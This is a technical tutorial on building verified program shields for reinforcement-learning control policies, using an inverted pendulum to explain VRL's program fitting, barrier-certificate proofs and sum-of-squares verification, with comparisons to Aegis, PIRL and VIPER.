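# Building verified program shields for neural control policies

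## What a program shield is and what you need to build one

A program shield is a short program that runs beside a neural network controlling a physical system. It checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that could take the system out of a region proven safe. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it over many simulated runs so that its actions collect more reward. Such a network can steady a quadcopter or keep a car in its lane, often better than conventional control software, but still sometimes fail for reasons nobody can determine by inspecting its weights. The shield leaves the network unchanged and adds a much simpler controller (often a single line of arithmetic), a safety proof for that controller, and a rule for switching between the network and the controller.

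Shields were developed before they were applied to neural networks. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned controllers, traces them to the runtime monitoring of programs and the formal supervision of feedback controllers in engineering. Early enforcement methods halted a program at its first violation or delayed its actions until they were shown to be harmless. Neither works for a circuit that must produce an output at every tick, so Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed a component that corrects a faulty output immediately and changes as little as possible. In their example, a traffic-light controller is too complex to verify, but its shield has to enforce only a few rules, such as never showing green to both roads at once. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017; published at AAAI 2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied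 shields to reinforcement learning, computing them from a coarse finite model of the environment. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, objected that finite models of continuous systems tend to be either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. Their method, VRL, instead uses a formula over the state variables, which can cover infinitely many states. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, later introduced Aegis, which changes both how the simple controller is built and the switching rule.

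### The pendulum and the basic terms

Zhu and colleagues explain VRL using an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a pivot and falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They chose it as a simple system related to Segway transporters and drones. Its *state* consists of the angle η from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The controller's *action* is a single continuous number, a, whose size determines how hard the controller pushes and whose sign determines the direction.

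The *neural policy* is the trained network, which takes η and ω and returns a. In the case study, it has two hidden layers, with 240 and 200 neurons.

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, and the *plant model* is the set of equations that stands in for it in a proof. For the pendulum these equations give the rate of change of the state, f(s, a), for a rod of known mass and length. A digital controller acts at fixed instants, so the model advances in discrete *time steps* of length t, 0.01 second in VRL's experiments, and holds the action constant during each step. Euler's method, the simplest way to step a differential equation forward, gives the next state:

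s′ = s + f(s, a) × t

The textbook equations of a pendulum contain a sine, but VRL's proof technique needs polynomials, so Zhu and colleagues replaced such terms with Taylor approximations. The model they verified therefore differs slightly from an ideal pendulum, even before accounting for real hardware.

Two sets of states complete the description. The *start states* are those in which both variables lie between −20 and 20 degrees (degrees per second, for the velocity). The *unsafe states* are those in which either variable reaches 90 in either direction:

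- start: |η| ≤ 20° and |ω| ≤ 20°
- unsafe: |η| ≥ 90° or |ω| ≥ 90°

A perfectly upright pendulum turning at 95 degrees per second therefore counts as unsafe, although it has not fallen.

A shield has to act before the system reaches the edge of the 90-degree box. Suppose a pendulum is at 89.5 degrees and moving outward at 80 degrees per second. Neither value breaks the limit, but after one step of 0.01 seconds the angle has grown by 0.8 degrees, to 90.3. No action at that step could have prevented this, because an action affects the angle only by first changing the velocity. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that has to brake long before it reaches a cliff.

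A usable safe region has to leave out states like this one, which are still within the limits but already beyond rescue. The mathematical object that does so is an *inductive invariant*: a set of states, written φ, with three properties. On the pendulum they come to this:

1. φ contains no unsafe state, so it lies wholly inside the 90-degree box.
2. φ contains every start state, so it covers the whole 20-degree box.
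3. From any state in φ, one time step under the controller leads to another state in φ.

The third property extends the guarantee to unlimited time. The pendulum starts in φ, so it is in φ after one step, hence after two, and so on without end. An invariant holds for a particular controller and plant model, and a change in either can break it. VRL writes φ as a polynomial inequality, E(η, ω) ≤ 0, and uses a constraint solver to find E. The region it found for the pendulum is substantially smaller than the box the limits allow.

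### Why testing falls short, and what network verifiers can do

Simulation is the natural first check on a neural policy, and it finds faults. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their policies 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time per run. On a stricter version of the pendulum task, which limited the angle to 23 degrees, the network on its own produced 60 unsafe cases.

On seven of the fifteen benchmarks in the VRL paper, the network never failed, but that doesn't prove it is safe. A network that fails in 0.3 percent of its runs would still complete a thousand independent runs without failing about one time in twenty (0.997 to the power 1,000 is roughly 0.05). More runs would reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it, since the start states form a continuum and any sample misses nearly all of them. A pendulum that stays up for fifty seconds could also drift slowly and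 fall in the second minute. Training can miss the same failure because it too estimates reward from runs of finite length. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*: deliberately searching for failing inputs is effective at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

Zhu and colleagues judged the network verifiers of 2019 ineffective for proving the network itself safe. These included Reluplex, a constraint solver for networks built from piecewise-linear neurons, and AI², which computes bounds on a network's outputs over whole sets of inputs. Such tools check how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, but they don't model the plant. Whether a pendulum falls depends on the loop between the network and the plant, in which each action changes the state and the new state becomes the next input,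 thousands of times over. The paper's results include no test of either tool, so the judgment rests on this argument, which seems sound for the tools the paper names.

Verifiers now cover the plant as well as the network, mostly over limited time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools on 12 benchmarks, with tasks such as checking whether two cars collide within 5 seconds, and say very large networks are still out of reach. *Vancomycert* (2026), a drug delivery case study, attributes the time limits of such tools to approximation errors that compound from step to step. For unlimited time, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a criterion for checking a network's outputs throughout an invariant proved beforehand. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, found proven invariant sets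 for all 45 of their test systems without altering the controller, and they describe the problem as well known to be hard.

The 2019 judgement therefore no longer holds in every case, but shields are still useful for two reasons. First, Song and colleagues look for regions the system never leaves, and their definition does not require such a region to contain every possible start state. Second, and more basically, a verifier can confirm safety only where the network is safe. The network on the 23-degree pendulum was unsafe from some start states, so no proof can cover them all, and its owner needs a way to prevent the failures.

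### Confining the network with a proof about something else

VRL constructs its proof for a stand-in. It fits a short *policy program* to the network's behaviour, and for the pendulum with the 90-degree limits the result is

P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω

Both coefficients are negative, so when the pendulum leans to the right and is moving further right, the program returns a large negative action, which pushes it back. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that a safety proof would be easier to construct for the plant under such a program than under the network, and for this pendulum the solver found an invariant.

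That proof does not apply to the network. P only approximates the network, so in some state the network may output an action far from any that P would return. As with testing, close agreement on a large sample of states would not rule this out, because the sample leaves other states unchecked.

VRL gets around this by using the program and its invariant while the system runs. Suppose the pendulum is in φ. The shield feeds the network's action into the plant model and computes the next state. If that state lies in φ, the shield lets the action through. Otherwise, it applies P's action instead, which the third property of the invariant guarantees will keep the pendulum in φ. In both cases the pendulum stays in φ, which contains no unsafe state, and the same argument applies at every later step.

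The guarantee would hold however the network chose its actions, even if it were badly trained or replaced by a random number generator, though P would then have to take over far more often. But the guarantee depends on the plant model, because the state the shield predicts has to be the state that actually follows.

In pseudocode, the finished pendulum shield looks like this:

```
def shield(eta, omega, a):            # a = the network's action
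    next_eta, next_omega = plant_model(eta, omega, a)
    if E(next_eta, next_omega) <= 0:  # next state is in the invariant
        return a
    else:
        return -12.05*eta - 5.87*omega
```

E is the polynomial that defines φ. The VRL paper gives three such polynomials in full for the 23-degree pendulum, where one linear formula was not enough. The first begins 17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω. Shi and colleagues print a VRL shield for a quadcopter with the same layout as the code above. It makes a prediction, runs a polynomial test, and then returns either the network's command or −0.12η − 0.97ω.

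An action that fails the test may still be safe. The pendulum may well be able to recover from some states outside φ, but the shield rejects actions that lead to them because no proof covers those states. Some *interventions*, the steps at which the shield replaces the network's action, are therefore unnecessary.

If P is safe by itself, the reason to keep the network is performance. On the 23-degree pendulum, the shielded network took an average of 44.2 steps to settle into a steady state, compared with 58.6 for the program alone.

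### What goes in and what comes out

| | Item | On the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A neural policy that answers queries | Takes η and ω, returns a |
| Input | A plant model with a time step | Equations for a known mass and length; 0.01 s |
| Input | The start states | Both variables within 20° |
| Input | The unsafe states | Either variable at 90° or beyond |
| Input | A sketch of the program | θ₁η + θ₂ω, with θ₁ and θ₂ blank |
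| Input | A sketch of the invariant | A polynomial of degree 4 or less, coefficients blank |
| Output | The policy program | −12.05η − 5.87ω |
| Output | The inductive invariant | E(η, ω) ≤ 0 |
| Output | The override rule | Pass a if the next state is in φ; otherwise apply P |

To synthesize a shield, you need the network's outputs for chosen states, but you don't need access to its weights. Shi and colleagues argue that this often makes a shield the only practical remedy, for instance when retraining costs too much or when a vendor keeps the network's parameters secret.

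The plant model requires more work. If the equations are unknown, Zhu and colleagues point to existing algorithms that infer a system's dynamics from experiments. If the equations are known but outside influences disturb the system, the model can include an extra term with fixed upper and lower bounds, and the proof must then hold for every value between them. Their lane-keeping benchmark models road curvature this way.

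The set of start states and the set of unsafe states together define what "safe" means. If the designer leaves a dangerous state out of the unsafe set, the proof will still succeed, but the shield will not protect against that state. Extra caution makes an invariant harder to find, because a larger unsafe set leaves less room for it and a larger set of start states forces it to cover more.

A *sketch* is a formula with its shape fixed and its numbers missing. For the invariant's sketch, the user only has to choose a maximum degree. With two variables and degree 4, there are 15 coefficients to find. A higher degree can describe more complicated regions but makes more work for the solver. If the solver finds no invariant of the permitted shape, the program may still be safe, and a richer sketch might make it possible to prove that. Choosing the program's sketch involves a bolder guess, that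 a formula with two unknown numbers can keep the pendulum safe in place of a network with hundreds of neurons.

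## Fitting a simple program to the network

Zhu and colleagues support that guess with an earlier experiment in robot control. A robot with a linear controller could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently, whereas one with a well-trained neural network could. A shield's task is closer to standing up than to walking, since the program only has to keep the plant safe when it takes over.

### The language and the blanks

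VRL's programs belong to a very small language, which three rules define:

- An *expression* is a number, a state variable, or a combination of smaller expressions under a basic operator such as + or ×. Adding and multiplying numbers and variables produces only polynomials.
- A *condition* requires an expression to be at most zero, the same form as an invariant.
- A *program* either returns an expression immediately or tests a condition first. If the condition holds, it returns one expression, and if not, it hands over to another, shorter program of the same kind.

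The language has no loops and no memory of earlier states.

The grammar allows polynomials of any degree, but for all fifteen benchmarks Zhu and colleagues used a linear sketch:

return θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θₙ₊₁

Here x₁ to xₙ are the state variables and the θs are the blanks. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues also drop the constant at the end, which leaves θ₁η + θ₂ω. The program then applies no push when the pendulum is upright and still, which is the right action there.

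The user writes no "if" statements in the sketch, though the finished program may contain several. In VRL the conditions are invariants, and a user could not be expected to guess all their coefficients. The algorithm adds conditions only when it cannot prove one formula safe from every start state. It then fits another formula for the remaining states and uses the proved regions as the conditions for choosing between formulas.

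### What counts as a good fit

The search needs a score for each candidate program P. Write π for the network. At a state s, the score is

- −(P(s) − π(s))² if s is safe
- −MAX if s is unsafe, where MAX is a large constant

The search adds up these scores along simulated runs and looks for the coefficients with the highest expected total. A perfect copy of the network that never reached an unsafe state would score zero, and everything else scores below it. (The squared difference is the version for the pendulum; the general algorithm allows any suitable measure of distance.)

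In an unsafe state, the program receives the penalty instead of being compared with the network, so it gains nothing by copying the network there. The penalty applies at each step spent in an unsafe state, so a program that lets the pendulum fall late scores better than one that lets it fall early. A good score does not prove that the program is safe; the proof is a separate, later step.

VRL runs the program, collects the states it reaches, and scores the program against the action the network would have taken in each. The states could instead be recorded while the network controls the pendulum, but a good network keeps the pendulum close to upright, so the recording would hold few states with a large lean. A program fitted to that recording would make small errors that carry the pendulum into leans the recording never included, where the program would have to extrapolate.

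This idea comes from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), an imitation learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes it, DAgger repeatedly collects runs under the current policy and trains a new policy on those runs and all earlier ones. VRL also collects new runs under the current policy for every update, but it doesn't keep them for later updates.

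### Two earlier ways of extracting a program

Two methods from 2018 had already used a network in this way, and Zhu and colleagues present VRL as a departure from both. One is PIRL, which Verma, Murali and colleagues introduced in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to produce controllers that people could read. Its search starts from a trained network, generates programs similar in structure to the current program, and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on a stored set of inputs. It then runs the new program and adds some of the inputs that program encounters to the set. Verma and colleagues explain the need for this with a steering program that drives into a wall. The network never drives into the wall, so inputs recorded from it would contain no guidance for that situation. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic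 Policies* (2025) classes the method as imitation learning through DAgger.

In PIRL the user does write the shape of the conditions. For a car in the racing simulator TORCS, the user's sketch allowed linear tests on the sensor readings, joined by "and" or "or", with a PID controller under each test. A PID controller is a standard formula that computes a command from the current error, its recent sum and its latest change. The search found a program for acceleration that used two of the 29 sensors. The program aims for an engine speed reading of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. A person can read this program and see that it drives a little slower when the car is off centre.

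Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, were after proofs. Their method, VIPER, extracts a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. It improves on DAgger by giving some states more weight than others, according to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the network, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a first and following the network from then on. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. It is large when a pole is about to fall, because a wrong move loses all later reward, and small when the pole is standing steadily. With this weighting, Bastani and colleagues obtained trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's, although *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov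 Decision Processes* later found that these trees still did not achieve the best available tradeoff between size and performance.

VRL has no such weighting, so it penalizes an error of 0.5 equally in every safe state, whether or not the error matters. But VRL needs less information from the network. VIPER needs either the Q-values or the probabilities the network assigns to its possible actions, and a vendor who supplies only a finished controller may provide neither.

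The larger difference is that Bastani and colleagues verified their trees only after extracting them, while VRL makes the proof part of the fitting. For a toy version of the video game Pong, their verifier found a case in which the tree missed the ball, and they fixed it by making the paddle slightly longer. That works in a toy game, but the owner of a quadcopter usually can't change the quadcopter to suit the controller. Their safety check for a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) covered only the first ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the plant. In VRL, when a proof fails, the algorithm fits another program from a smaller set of start states, so every program it returns has a proof, and that proof covers any number of time steps.

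### The random search, line by line

For the pendulum, the search for θ₁ and θ₂ looks like this:

```
theta = [0, 0]                                        # 1
repeat until theta settles:                           # 2
    delta = random_gaussian(size=2)                   # 3
    runs_plus  = simulate(theta + nu*delta)           # 4
    runs_minus = simulate(theta - nu*delta)           # 5
    slope = (score(runs_plus) - score(runs_minus)) / nu
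    theta = theta + alpha * slope * delta             # 6
return theta                                          # 7
```

Line 1 starts with a program that always returns zero, under which the pendulum falls. Line 3 draws a random direction in the space of coefficients. Lines 4 and 5 move a small distance nu along that direction, once forwards and once backwards, and run each of the two programs in the plant model. Line 6 compares their scores and moves theta forwards if the forward program did better, which means the slope is positive, or backwards if the backward program did better. The learning rate alpha sets the length of the step.

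The method needs only the network's outputs at the states the two programs reach, and no derivative of the network or the plant. On the seven simplest benchmarks, building a shield took between 41 and 168 seconds, and Zhu and colleagues found that most of that time was spent querying the network.

This example works through one update by hand, using invented numbers. Suppose the network follows the rule −12η − 6ω, the current coefficients are (−10, −5), the random direction is (2, −1), and nu and alpha are both 0.1. The forward program then has coefficients (−9.8, −5.1) and the backward program (−10.2, −4.9). To keep the sums short, each run has only two states, both safe. Angles are in radians.

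| Program | State (η, ω) | Network's action | Program's action | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | (0.3, 0) | −3.60 | −2.94 | 0.4356 |
| Forward | (0.2, −0.2) | −1.20 | −0.94 | 0.0676 |
| Backward | (0.3, 0) | −3.60 | −3.06 | 0.2916 |
| Backward | (0.2, −0.3) | −0.60 | −0.57 | 0.0009 |

The forward program scores −0.5032 and the backward program −0.2925. The slope is (−0.5032 + 0.2925) / 0.1 = −2.107, and the step is 0.1 × −2.107 × (2, −1), or about (−0.42, +0.21). The new coefficients are (−10.42, −4.79).

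The first coefficient has moved towards the network's −12, while the second has moved away from −6. This is normal for this kind of search, because each step changes both coefficients along a single random direction, and here the gain on the first outweighed the loss on the second. Other draws change them in different combinations, and averaged over many draws, the steps follow the direction in which the score rises fastest. The two runs also passed through different second states, so the comparison depends on where each program leads the pendulum as well as how closely it copies the network.

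On the real pendulum task, the search ended at −12.05η − 5.87ω, the program in the shield described earlier. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the search always finds the best coefficients. The score can have several peaks, and a search that only moves toward higher scores may stop at a lower peak.

### Choosing the sketch and the penalty

A richer sketch could follow the network more closely, but the number of blanks grows quickly. For the platoon of eight cars, which has 16 state variables, a linear formula has 17 coefficients and a full quadratic has 153. The proof also becomes harder. If the plant model is linear and the invariant has degree 4, the solver must handle polynomials of degree 4 for a linear program and degree 8 for a quadratic one. Every published VRL result uses the linear sketch, so there is no evidence on whether a polynomial program would be worth the extra work.

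A single linear formula was enough on eleven of the fifteen benchmarks. The quadcopter, the pendulum with the 23-degree limit, the cart-pole and the platoon of four cars each needed two to four. How much room the limits leave probably matters more than the number of variables. The pendulum, which has two variables, needed three formulas with the 23-degree limit but only one with the looser 90-degree limit. The largest system, an oscillator with a filter and 18 variables, also needed only one.

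According to Zhu and colleagues, a proof that keeps failing even for a small patch of start states has at least two possible causes. The sketch may be too weak, or the network may itself be unsafe from those states, which makes it a poor model for the program to imitate. The algorithm cannot determine which cause applies. A user can try a richer sketch, or run the network from the patch and see whether it fails.

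A weak sketch can produce a program that passes the proof but fits the network badly. For decision trees, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree that approximates the network poorly will also perform poorly. The same happens with VRL's programs. On the cart-pole, the program alone took 1,912.6 steps on average to settle, while the shielded network took 681.3. This is tolerable for a shield because the program is in control only occasionally and the proof doesn't depend on the fit.

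The penalty has to be set carefully, and Zhu and colleagues give no value for MAX. In the worked example, suppose the forward program's second state had been unsafe and MAX had been 100. The slope would have been about −1,001 instead of −2.1, and the update would have moved the coefficients to roughly (−210, +95). A positive coefficient on the velocity pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. So the penalty and the learning rate have to be chosen together. If both runs enter unsafe states for the same number of steps, the penalties cancel and do not guide the search.

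A large penalty has a drawback even when the search works well. The oscillator's network failed in 371 of 1,000 runs, so the search encountered many unsafe states and the penalties dominated the score. Zhu and colleagues say that the resulting program prioritized safety over resembling the network, and that this is why about one in four of its shield's interventions prevented nothing.

### Does the program need a network to imitate?

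One could train a safe linear program directly by reinforcement learning, without the network. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the pendulum, also requiring the action to stay strictly between −1 and 1, as it might have to on a device with little power. The program above would break that limit immediately. At the corner of the start box, where the pendulum leans 20 degrees and moves outward at 20 degrees per second, the program returns about −6.3 if the angles are in radians. A program that stays within the limit needs much smaller coefficients, but they must still be large enough to overcome gravity, which leaves a narrow range of workable coefficients.

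They report that direct training failed with both policy gradient methods (which adjust a policy's parameters along an estimated slope of its reward) and random search, despite many attempts to tune the learning rates and rewards. They attribute the failure to overfitting. By imitating a neural network instead, they quickly found a single linear formula that met the limit.

The success shows that a suitable program existed within the sketch, so the earlier attempts failed because the search did not find it. Verma and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Reward adds up over a long run and gives little information about which action was at fault, whereas the distance from a network gives a target at every state. They too report that the network was key to finding a program that could complete a lap in TORCS. But their search had to choose the structure of a program as well as its numbers, which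 is much harder than finding two coefficients. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, which rewards they tried, or how far the failed programs fell short. Their result covers one system under one restriction, and a different reward might have worked.

Shi and colleagues argue against imitating the network, because it is not guaranteed to be safe and a program that copies it may learn its unsafe behaviour. Aegis instead starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control engineering for computing the linear controller that minimises a combined penalty on deviation and effort. It then refines this controller using the environment's reward. On all eight of their test systems, this produced a linear program that passed their safety check without any imitation.

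That is good evidence that imitation is often unnecessary. It doesn't address the pendulum experiment, because none of the eight safety specifications limits the action. Zhu and colleagues had also objected that LQR on its own ignores the unsafe states and regularly violates safety constraints. Shi and colleagues' results support this objection. When they used the LQR controller without refinement, an average of 43 runs in 1,000 became unsafe, compared with none for the full method. This shows that the first controller needs refining, but not whether reward refines it better than imitation would, because they ran no version of Aegis with imitation in place of reward.

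Shi and colleagues' argument about unsafe teachers is right about pure imitation but only partly right about VRL, which penalizes unsafe runs and rejects any program it cannot prove safe. In their tests, VRL's shields allowed no unsafe runs on any of the eight systems. Some of the problem remains because the penalty applies only once a state is unsafe, while the mistake that causes a fall happens earlier, in a state that still counts as safe. In that earlier state, the score rewards the program for copying the mistake, and only the penalty later in the run counteracts this. The likely result is more failed proofs or a program that fits the network badly, as on the oscillator, rather than an unsafe shield.

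Zhu and colleagues also favor imitation because a program that resembles the network should interrupt it less often. Aegis interrupted less than VRL without using imitation, but it also uses a different test for when to intervene, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Settling the question would require fitting the same sketch once by distance and once by reward, with the same proof and runtime test for both. Until then, LQR with refinement looks like the less demanding place to start when a linear model describes the plant well, and imitation is worth trying when the action has a tight limit or direct training has already failed.

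## Proving the program safe

The search for coefficients produces a program but does not prove it safe. The proof depends on E, the polynomial that defines the invariant φ. E is a *barrier certificate*, a polynomial whose sign separates the states the program can reach from the unsafe ones.

### Three conditions on one polynomial

Let s be a state and s′ the state one time step later, when the program P chooses the action. Zhu and colleagues require three things of E:

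- unsafe condition: E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- start condition: E(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s
- step condition: E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every transition from s to s′

Since φ is the set of states where E is at most zero, it contains every start state by the start condition and no unsafe state by the unsafe condition. If s is in φ, then E(s) is at most zero. By the step condition, E(s′) is no larger than E(s), so s′ is also in φ. Thus φ has the three properties of an inductive invariant.

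Only the step condition involves the program and the plant model. The other two depend on the sets the designer wrote down.

A system with one variable is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the plant and the program together give s′ = 0.9s, the start states are those with |s| ≤ 1, and the unsafe states are those with |s| ≥ 2. Take E = s² − 2.

- In an unsafe state s² is at least 4, so E is at least 2.
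- In a start state s² is at most 1, so E is at most −1.
- Along a step, E(s′) − E(s) = 0.81s² − s² = −0.19s², which is never positive.

The program is therefore safe for unlimited time, and the invariant φ is the interval |s| ≤ √2 (about 1.41). From s = 1, E falls from −1 to −1.19 and then to −1.34. The certificate proves that the states in φ are safe, but it doesn't establish whether states outside φ are safe. For example, s = 1.9 is outside φ because E is 1.61 there, yet the program would bring it back inside in three steps (1.71, 1.54, 1.39) without ever reaching 2.

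### How a solver finds the coefficients

Guessing E works for one variable but not for a pendulum, let alone a platoon of cars. VRL starts from the invariant's sketch, or *template*, which contains every monomial (a product of variables, such as η³ω) up to the chosen degree. For the one-variable system and degree 2, the template is

E(s) = c₂s² + c₁s + c₀

The step condition then requires 0.19c₂s² + 0.1c₁s ≥ 0 for every s. If c₁ were nonzero, the second term would outweigh the first near s = 0 and make the sum negative on one side of zero. So c₁ must be zero, and c₂ cannot be negative. The start condition becomes c₂ + c₀ ≤ 0, and the unsafe condition becomes 4c₂ + c₀ > 0. With c₂ = 1, any c₀ in the range −4 < c₀ ≤ −1 satisfies both.

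That range includes both s² − 2 and s² − 3.9. The invariant for s² − 3.9 extends to |s| ≤ 1.97 and would leave a network much more room. Both functions satisfy the three conditions, none of which favors a larger region.

With more variables, the difficulty is the phrase "for every s", which stands for infinitely many inequalities. Sum-of-squares programming replaces them with a single algebraic question. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere, so a solver can look for such a sum instead of checking states. To do this, it writes the polynomial as

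p(s) = zᵀQz

where z is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix of numbers. If Q is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that zᵀQz is at least zero for every vector z, then p is a sum of squares. For the step condition above, z = (1, s) and

```
Q = [ 0         0.05*c1 ]
    [ 0.05*c1   0.19*c2 ]
```

If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero in its top-left corner, the rest of its first row must also be zero, which again gives c₁ = 0 and c₂ ≥ 0.

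The entries of Q depend linearly on the unknown coefficients. Finding coefficients that make such matrices positive semidefinite is a *semidefinite programming* problem. Such problems are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor local answer, as the random search for the program can. Zhu and colleagues used the commercial solver Mosek. They also mention a method that uses a theorem of linear algebra to eliminate "for every s" and passes the remaining formula to a general constraint solver, but they chose the convex method for efficiency.

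The start and unsafe conditions need an extra device, because they apply only to part of the state space. Take the pendulum with the 90-degree limits. Inside the start box, 20² − η² and 20² − ω² are both at least zero. The standard encoding asks for two further polynomials, σ₁ and σ₂, each a sum of squares, such that

−E − σ₁·(20² − η²) − σ₂·(20² − ω²) is a sum of squares

At a start state, neither product is negative, so E can't be positive. Outside the box, the products may be negative, so the expression doesn't rule out a positive E.

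The unsafe set is the outside of a box, which takes more than one condition. A pendulum is unsafe as soon as it breaks any one of its four limits, so E has to be positive beyond each face of the box separately:

- right face: E − ε − σ₃·(η − 90) is a sum of squares
- left face: E − ε − σ₄·(−η − 90) is a sum of squares
- upper face: E − ε − σ₅·(ω − 90) is a sum of squares
- lower face: E − ε − σ₆·(−ω − 90) is a sum of squares

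Each σ is again an unknown sum of squares. The small positive number ε is needed because a sum of squares can equal zero, and the unsafe condition requires a value greater than zero. A system with limits on all n variables has 2n faces, so the eight-car platoon, with 16 variables, has 32.

An odd-degree E cannot work for a box. The box has faces on every side and everything outside them is unsafe, so E must be positive far out in every direction. The leading part of a cubic changes sign when s changes to −s, so a cubic E would be negative far out in some direction.

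### A step condition that asks for too much

Induction needs only that every state inside φ leads to a state inside φ. VRL's step condition requires that E not rise along any transition, including those that begin far outside the limits, where the program will never take the plant. This stricter requirement can rule out every certificate for a program that is safe.

The program s′ = 0.8s + 0.05s³, with the same start and unsafe states as before, is safe because every state with |s| < 2 moves toward zero (1.9 goes to 1.86). Beyond that limit, the cubic term pushes states farther from zero, and 10 goes to 58. Any polynomial that is at most zero on the start states and positive at every |s| ≥ 2 must eventually grow without bound in both directions, so it rises along the jump from 10 to 58 or a similar jump farther out. Therefore, no polynomial of any degree meets all three conditions.

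The remedy is to impose the step condition only where it matters, on states within the limits. For |s| ≤ 2, E = s² − 2 works again, because

E(s′) − E(s) = s²·((0.8 + 0.05s²)² − 1)

and the inner bracket is at most 1 there. The induction still goes through, since φ lies entirely within the limits. The solver's task stays convex as well: it needs one more multiplier, applied to the known polynomial 4 − s².

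Zhu and colleagues must have used some restriction of this kind, although their paper doesn't describe one. They report certificates of degree 4 for the Duffing oscillator, a spring-like system whose equations contain −x³. But under Euler's method, a state far enough from the origin lands much farther out after one step, so no polynomial of degree 4 can satisfy the three conditions as printed over the whole plane.

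The literature on barrier certificates offers another relaxation. Kong, He and colleagues proposed an "exponential condition" in 2013 for systems in continuous time. Its counterpart for discrete steps is

E(s′) ≤ λE(s), for a fixed number λ ≥ 0

If E(s) is at most zero, then so is λE(s), and induction works as before. VRL's condition is the case λ = 1. With λ = 0.9, the system may move from a state inside the invariant where E = −1 to one where E = −0.9, which VRL's condition would forbid. But from a state outside the invariant where E = 1, it must move to one where E is at most 0.9. No single λ is least restrictive for every state, so a user would try several.

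Replacing λ with an unknown sum of squares σ(s) brings the condition even closer to the one required for induction. But the condition then contains the product of two unknowns, σ and E, so the problem is no longer convex.

### What a higher degree costs

A template of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, the number of ways to choose d items from n + d. Zhu and colleagues timed the verification of three benchmarks at degrees 2, 4 and 8, with a two-hour limit. The last two columns compare their times with the size of Q for a single polynomial of each degree.

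| Benchmark | Variables | Degree | Coefficients in E | Rows in Q | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | none found in 2 hours |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 22.6 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 45 | 15 | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving | 4 | 2 | 15 | 5 | none found in 2 hours |
| Self-driving | 4 | 4 | 70 | 15 | 24 s |
| Self-driving | 4 | 8 | 495 | 70 | 25.1 s |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 2 | 153 | 17 | 172.9 s |
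| 8-car platoon | 16 | 4 | 4,845 | 153 | 540.2 s |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 8 | 735,471 | 4,845 | none found in 2 hours |

The two-hour failures have different causes. On the platoon at degree 8, the likely cause is the size of Q, which has 4,845 rows and nearly 12 million distinct entries. On the pendulum at degree 2, the solver has only six numbers to find, so the cause can't be size and is probably the shape of the region.

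With a quadratic E in two variables, a bounded invariant is an ellipse. Suppose both variables start within 20 degrees and must stay below 23. An ellipse that contains the corners of the start box has to bulge past 23 in at least one variable; a circle through the corners, for example, has a radius of 28.3. Degree 4 allows squarer shapes. The region

η⁴ − 0.5η²ω² + ω⁴ ≤ 240,000

contains the whole start box and reaches no farther than 22.5 in either variable. Zhu and colleagues don't give the limits for this test, so the explanation is a conjecture, and a real certificate would have to satisfy the step condition too. But it fits the pattern in the table, where the two small systems fail at degree 2 and then take almost the same time at degrees 4 and 8.

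The number of variables therefore matters much more than the degree does on a small system. Two features of the plant add to the computation. If the equations contain a cubic term, E(s′) has three times the degree of E, so a certificate of degree 4 leads to a step condition of degree 12. A bounded disturbance also counts as another variable in the step condition. In lane keeping, which has four state variables and treats the road's curvature as the disturbance, a polynomial of degree 4 has 126 terms instead of 70.

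Zhu and colleagues chose degree 4 for all fifteen benchmarks. The degree affects verification time, how often the finished shield intervenes, and how long each check takes.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search rules out only certificates of one shape for one program, and that program may still be safe. The search may fail because the degree is too low or because the step condition is too strict, as it was in the cubic example.

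The sum-of-squares test can also reject a valid certificate. Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares, such as Motzkin's example

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1

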